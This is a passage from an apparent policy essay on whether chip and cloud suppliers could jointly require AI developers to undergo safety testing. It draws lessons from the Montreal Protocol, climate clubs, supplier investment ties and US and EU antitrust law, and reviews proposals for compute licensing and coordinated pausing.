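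The kind of organisation may matter too. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) says that Drezner's original argument has held up well and adds that small bodies such as the European Union should be better than the United Nations at getting their members to cooperate. That is encouraging for compute, since only a few countries control the main chokepoints. Drezner's work also suggests that if several suppliers threaten a developer but have only issued a joint statement, the developer may need to hold out only until one of them wants its business back.

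### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a group that held together is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the layer. A country that gave up CFCs would pay for the change while everyone shared the benefit, so each had a reason to let others go first.

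The treaty dealt with this partly through trade. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in January 1990, and exports to them starting in January 1993. Members also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals. But a non-member could keep trading if the members found that it was obeying the treaty's limits and had supplied the data to prove it. This was an unusually good release condition because it depended on what a country did rather than whether it had signed.

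Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the threat of these restrictions was enough, so members never had to impose them. The threat was believable because members stood to gain by carrying it out. A ban on trade would keep factories from moving to countries outside the treaty, which would have taken business from members without helping the ozone layer. In the four-supplier example, by contrast, each supplier that carries out the threat loses money.

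Trade also gave each country more reason to join as others joined. Suppose a country would save $30 million by staying out and keeping its CFCs, but lose $5 million in trade for every other country that joins. If five others have joined, it loses $25 million and stays out. If seven have joined, it loses $35 million and is better off joining, which makes staying out more expensive for the next country. Once more than six countries have joined, all the others have a reason to join too.

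By the same arithmetic, every country may stay out if the treaty never reaches six members. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe linking trade to a shared benefit as, at best, a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Montreal Protocol started with enough large economies to get past such a threshold.

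India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because it planned to expand its use of CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. According to Barrett, rich countries had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007 into a fund that covered poorer members' costs. It's hard to say how much the shrinking market and the promised money each influenced India's decision. Brack reports that even the negotiators later disagreed about which of the trade rules' two aims had mattered more.

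CFCs were also an easy problem in several ways. Substitutes were affordable, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make them, so the treaty gave those companies a new market to replace the old one. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes how the treaty's members control trade through compulsory import and export licences. The treaty didn't prevent all cheating. Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012. But scientists could detect that rise by measuring the air, without anyone's permission, and they traced much of it to eastern China.

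### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how a similar arrangement might reduce carbon emissions. Members of his club agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. He divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join at different carbon prices and at tariffs of up to 10%.

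Without a tariff, no stable club cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough for most regions to join, and at $50 it took about 5%. At $100, broad participation was hard to get with any tariff he tried. So a modest penalty can hold a large group together, but only while obeying the rule is fairly cheap. This matches the earlier inequality, in which a high K can outweigh even a large D.

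A tariff raises money for the countries that charge it, which makes it easier to keep up than a refusal to trade. Compute suppliers could likewise charge untested developers more. A 5% surcharge on $20 billion of annual compute spending would be $1 billion, more than the $0.7 billion cost of the six-week test in the running example. The suppliers would earn more by enforcing the norm, so none would need to be paid to stay in the group, though a supplier could still win business by leaving off the surcharge. However, competitors that agree on a surcharge are fixing prices, which is illegal in most countries unless a government imposes the charge.

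Nordhaus also assumes in his calculations that non-members don't retaliate. Barrett doubts that a group could use blunt trade penalties to enforce a climate treaty that other countries thought unfair, because those countries might respond with a trade war. He adds that countries which expect real penalties may insist on weaker rules. AI developers asked to help write a safety norm could do the same.

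### How far the comparison holds for AI

| Condition | CFCs under the Montreal Protocol | Compute and AI safety norms |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | Affordable substitutes | Low for a notice or a short test, high for a limit on training |
| Number of producers | Fairly few | Very few for advanced chips and chipmaking machines, more for cloud services |
| Checking the trade | Licences, and measurements of the air | Records of new chips, weaker records of old and smuggled ones |
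| Checking the conduct | Largely the same as checking the trade | Needs access to the developer or its evaluator |
| What members gain by excluding outsiders | Keeps production from moving away | Usually nothing, and a lost customer |

AI meets the concentration condition better than it meets the others. Far fewer companies can make the most advanced chips than there were CFC factories, and a country outside the group can't quickly build that capacity itself, as China has been trying to do since 2014.

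The comparison with CFCs fails on verification. CFCs do their damage when they escape, so a country that stops making and importing them has achieved the treaty's aim. Compute is only an input, and inspectors can't tell from customs records whether a developer tested the model it built. The Montreal negotiators faced a similar problem when they considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them. Experts judged the ban impractical, and members never adopted it.

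The gains from exclusion also differ. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could sell substitutes for CFCs. A chip maker that turns away a developer whose models haven't been safety-tested has no safer product to sell it instead. Safety testing uses some compute, but far less than training.

### Suppliers with several interests

When a supplier tells a developer to run a test, the developer has reason to ask what else the supplier wants. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A supplier that has invested in a developer lowers the value of its own stake if it cuts the developer off. This makes a threat to do so less believable, although it may reassure the developer that the supplier wants it to survive.

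A supplier that competes with the developer has the opposite problem. Google could gain customers for its own model, Gemini, if it stopped serving Anthropic, so Anthropic would find the threat easy to believe. But Anthropic might also doubt that Google would restore its access to the machines if it passed the test. In the inequality, competition raises *p* and lowers *a*.

Nvidia's recent deals with cloud companies suggest how much control a chip maker can gain over customers it never sells to. Under a programme that began in July 2026, Nvidia promises to rent part of a new data centre and guarantees the owner a minimum revenue, which makes it easier for the owner to borrow. In return, Nvidia gets a share of any revenue above the minimum. By 26 July it had committed $36 billion, typically over six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative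 after reported partner backlash*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some of these partners to rent its chips only to customers it approved. Nvidia also preferred to divide the capacity among several smaller AI companies rather than let one large customer take most of it. Some partners objected, and people inside Nvidia worried about attention from competition authorities. The newspaper said that Nvidia had put some deals on hold. Nvidia denied pausing deals and told Tom's Hardware that the programme was "still in place" and continued to evolve, but its statement did not address customer approval.

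Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips rented from the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, a blog about AI. If the report is right, Nvidia found a way around the difficulty that chip makers have with developers that rent. If contracts like those gave Nvidia the right to approve customers, it could demand an evaluator's report from Anthropic without cutting off either cloud company. But the reported purpose was commercial, and Nvidia could just as easily use this power to favour developers in which it has invested. Partners that objected to the power for business reasons might accept a narrower one, limited to a published safety condition that Nvidia couldn't change at will.

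### When refusing together is illegal

A company acting alone can usually choose its customers under US law, unless it is using a monopoly to shut out competition. Competitors that act together face more legal risk, because the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times its losses. If four cloud providers illegally agreed to cut off a developer and cost it $2 billion, they could owe it $6 billion.

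Good intentions offer little protection under antitrust law. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants at the city's expense, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The fees were low enough to hurt the quality of the defence, many officials sympathised, and the city gave in within two weeks. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court still ruled that the boycott was illegal price fixing, whatever its social benefits.

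Suppliers enforcing a safety test could point out that they weren't asking for more money. The Court made a similar distinction in the lawyers' case, contrasting the lawyers with Black residents of a Mississippi town who had boycotted white merchants to win equal rights. But a cloud provider that also sells AI models stands to gain when a rival developer loses its compute, so a court might not accept that the provider had no commercial interest.

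Two older cases are closer to an AI safety boycott. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. It held that the members couldn't set up a private system of enforcement even if copying was wrong. In 1978 it rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. Courts don't automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal. Since 1985 they have looked more closely at whether the group has market power or controls something its rivals need, and a group of leading compute suppliers would meet both conditions.

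Competition law therefore hinders the reassurance that Drezner considered so important. Each supplier may decide independently to require an evaluator's report, but if suppliers assure each other that none of them will serve a developer without one, those assurances are evidence of an illegal agreement. It would be safer for each supplier to publish its terms separately and let the rest decide whether to follow, but that would leave the group about as fragile as Drezner's unorganised coalitions.

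The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and normally treats a collective boycott as having that purpose. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Unlike US law, the EU treaty allows an exemption if an agreement improves products or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A joint requirement to test models might qualify, but the companies would have to prove it, and shutting a developer out completely would be hard to justify if a milder measure could work.

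European guidelines from 2023 are more permissive toward agreements on sustainability, which includes human rights as well as the environment. Companies may agree to follow a precise requirement in a binding international treaty, even if governments aren't enforcing it properly. Nobody has tested whether this would cover AI safety.

A government mandate would remove most of the legal risk. Suppliers that refuse untested developers because the law requires it have not agreed to anything among themselves. Under EU law, companies also aren't liable for conduct the state left them no freedom to avoid. The mandate would also solve the four-supplier problem if it applied to all four.

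An official's encouragement doesn't protect companies from competition claims. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies couldn't defend price fixing by showing that officials knew of the scheme and approved. Under the US Defense Production Act, however, the government can formally sponsor voluntary agreements between companies, which gives them a defence against such claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Suppliers may also lobby together for a law, and the Court has long protected such lobbying even when the companies would profit from the law.

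### Proposals for joint conditions on compute

Most proposals to make access to compute depend on safety start with governments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the treaties and institutions that researchers had suggested since 2023. The simplest mechanism comes from Robert Trager and colleagues, who would require a licence to train any model above a certain amount of compute and have compute providers turn away companies without one. The government would decide what counted as a breach and who had committed one, so suppliers would not need to agree among themselves.

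The same proposal has a second layer for countries. An international organisation would certify that a country's regulators enforce the agreed standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. This would work much like the Montreal Protocol, which also gave countries that hadn't joined a reason to do so. But the proposal also covers goods whose makers used AI somewhere in the supply chain, which might soon include half the world's products. The Montreal negotiators gave up on a far simpler rule for goods made with CFCs.

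The threshold is still in dispute, with proposals in the review ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. At the rate Heim and colleagues assumed for Nvidia's H100 chips, a server with eight of them could perform 10²¹ operations in about a week. At that threshold, providers would have to check a huge number of customers and would be tempted to approve most of them with little scrutiny. At 10²⁵, they would deal mainly with large developers they already know.

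Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty in which government AI safety institutes audit models above the threshold and can order a pause. They also want cloud providers to verify their customers. To attract countries without leading developers, the review discusses sharing AI technology with them, which would serve the same purpose as the Montreal fund. Countries with leading developers would be harder to sign up. The United States would have to let a foreign institute's findings count against its own companies, and China would want assurance that it would actually receive chips in return for giving up the chance to smuggle them. Scholefield and colleagues concede that a treaty may require the public and policymakers to see the risks differently.

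In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers themselves stop certain work together whenever one of their models turns out to have dangerous abilities, and resume after meeting agreed safety conditions. Developers could pause voluntarily, by contract, through a shared auditor or because a law required it. Alaga and Schuett warned that the arrangement might violate competition law, for much the same reason as a suppliers' boycott.

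Developers have their own reason to prefer rules that bind everyone. According to thezvi, Anthropic commits in its prospectus to accepting outside evaluators on its own, but treats any further slowdown as a step for the whole industry. In the running example, most of the $0.7 billion cost of the six-week test comes from a rival that is about to launch. That cost would shrink if every supplier required the rival to take the same test, and a developer that refused to be the only one tested might accept the test as a condition on everyone's compute.
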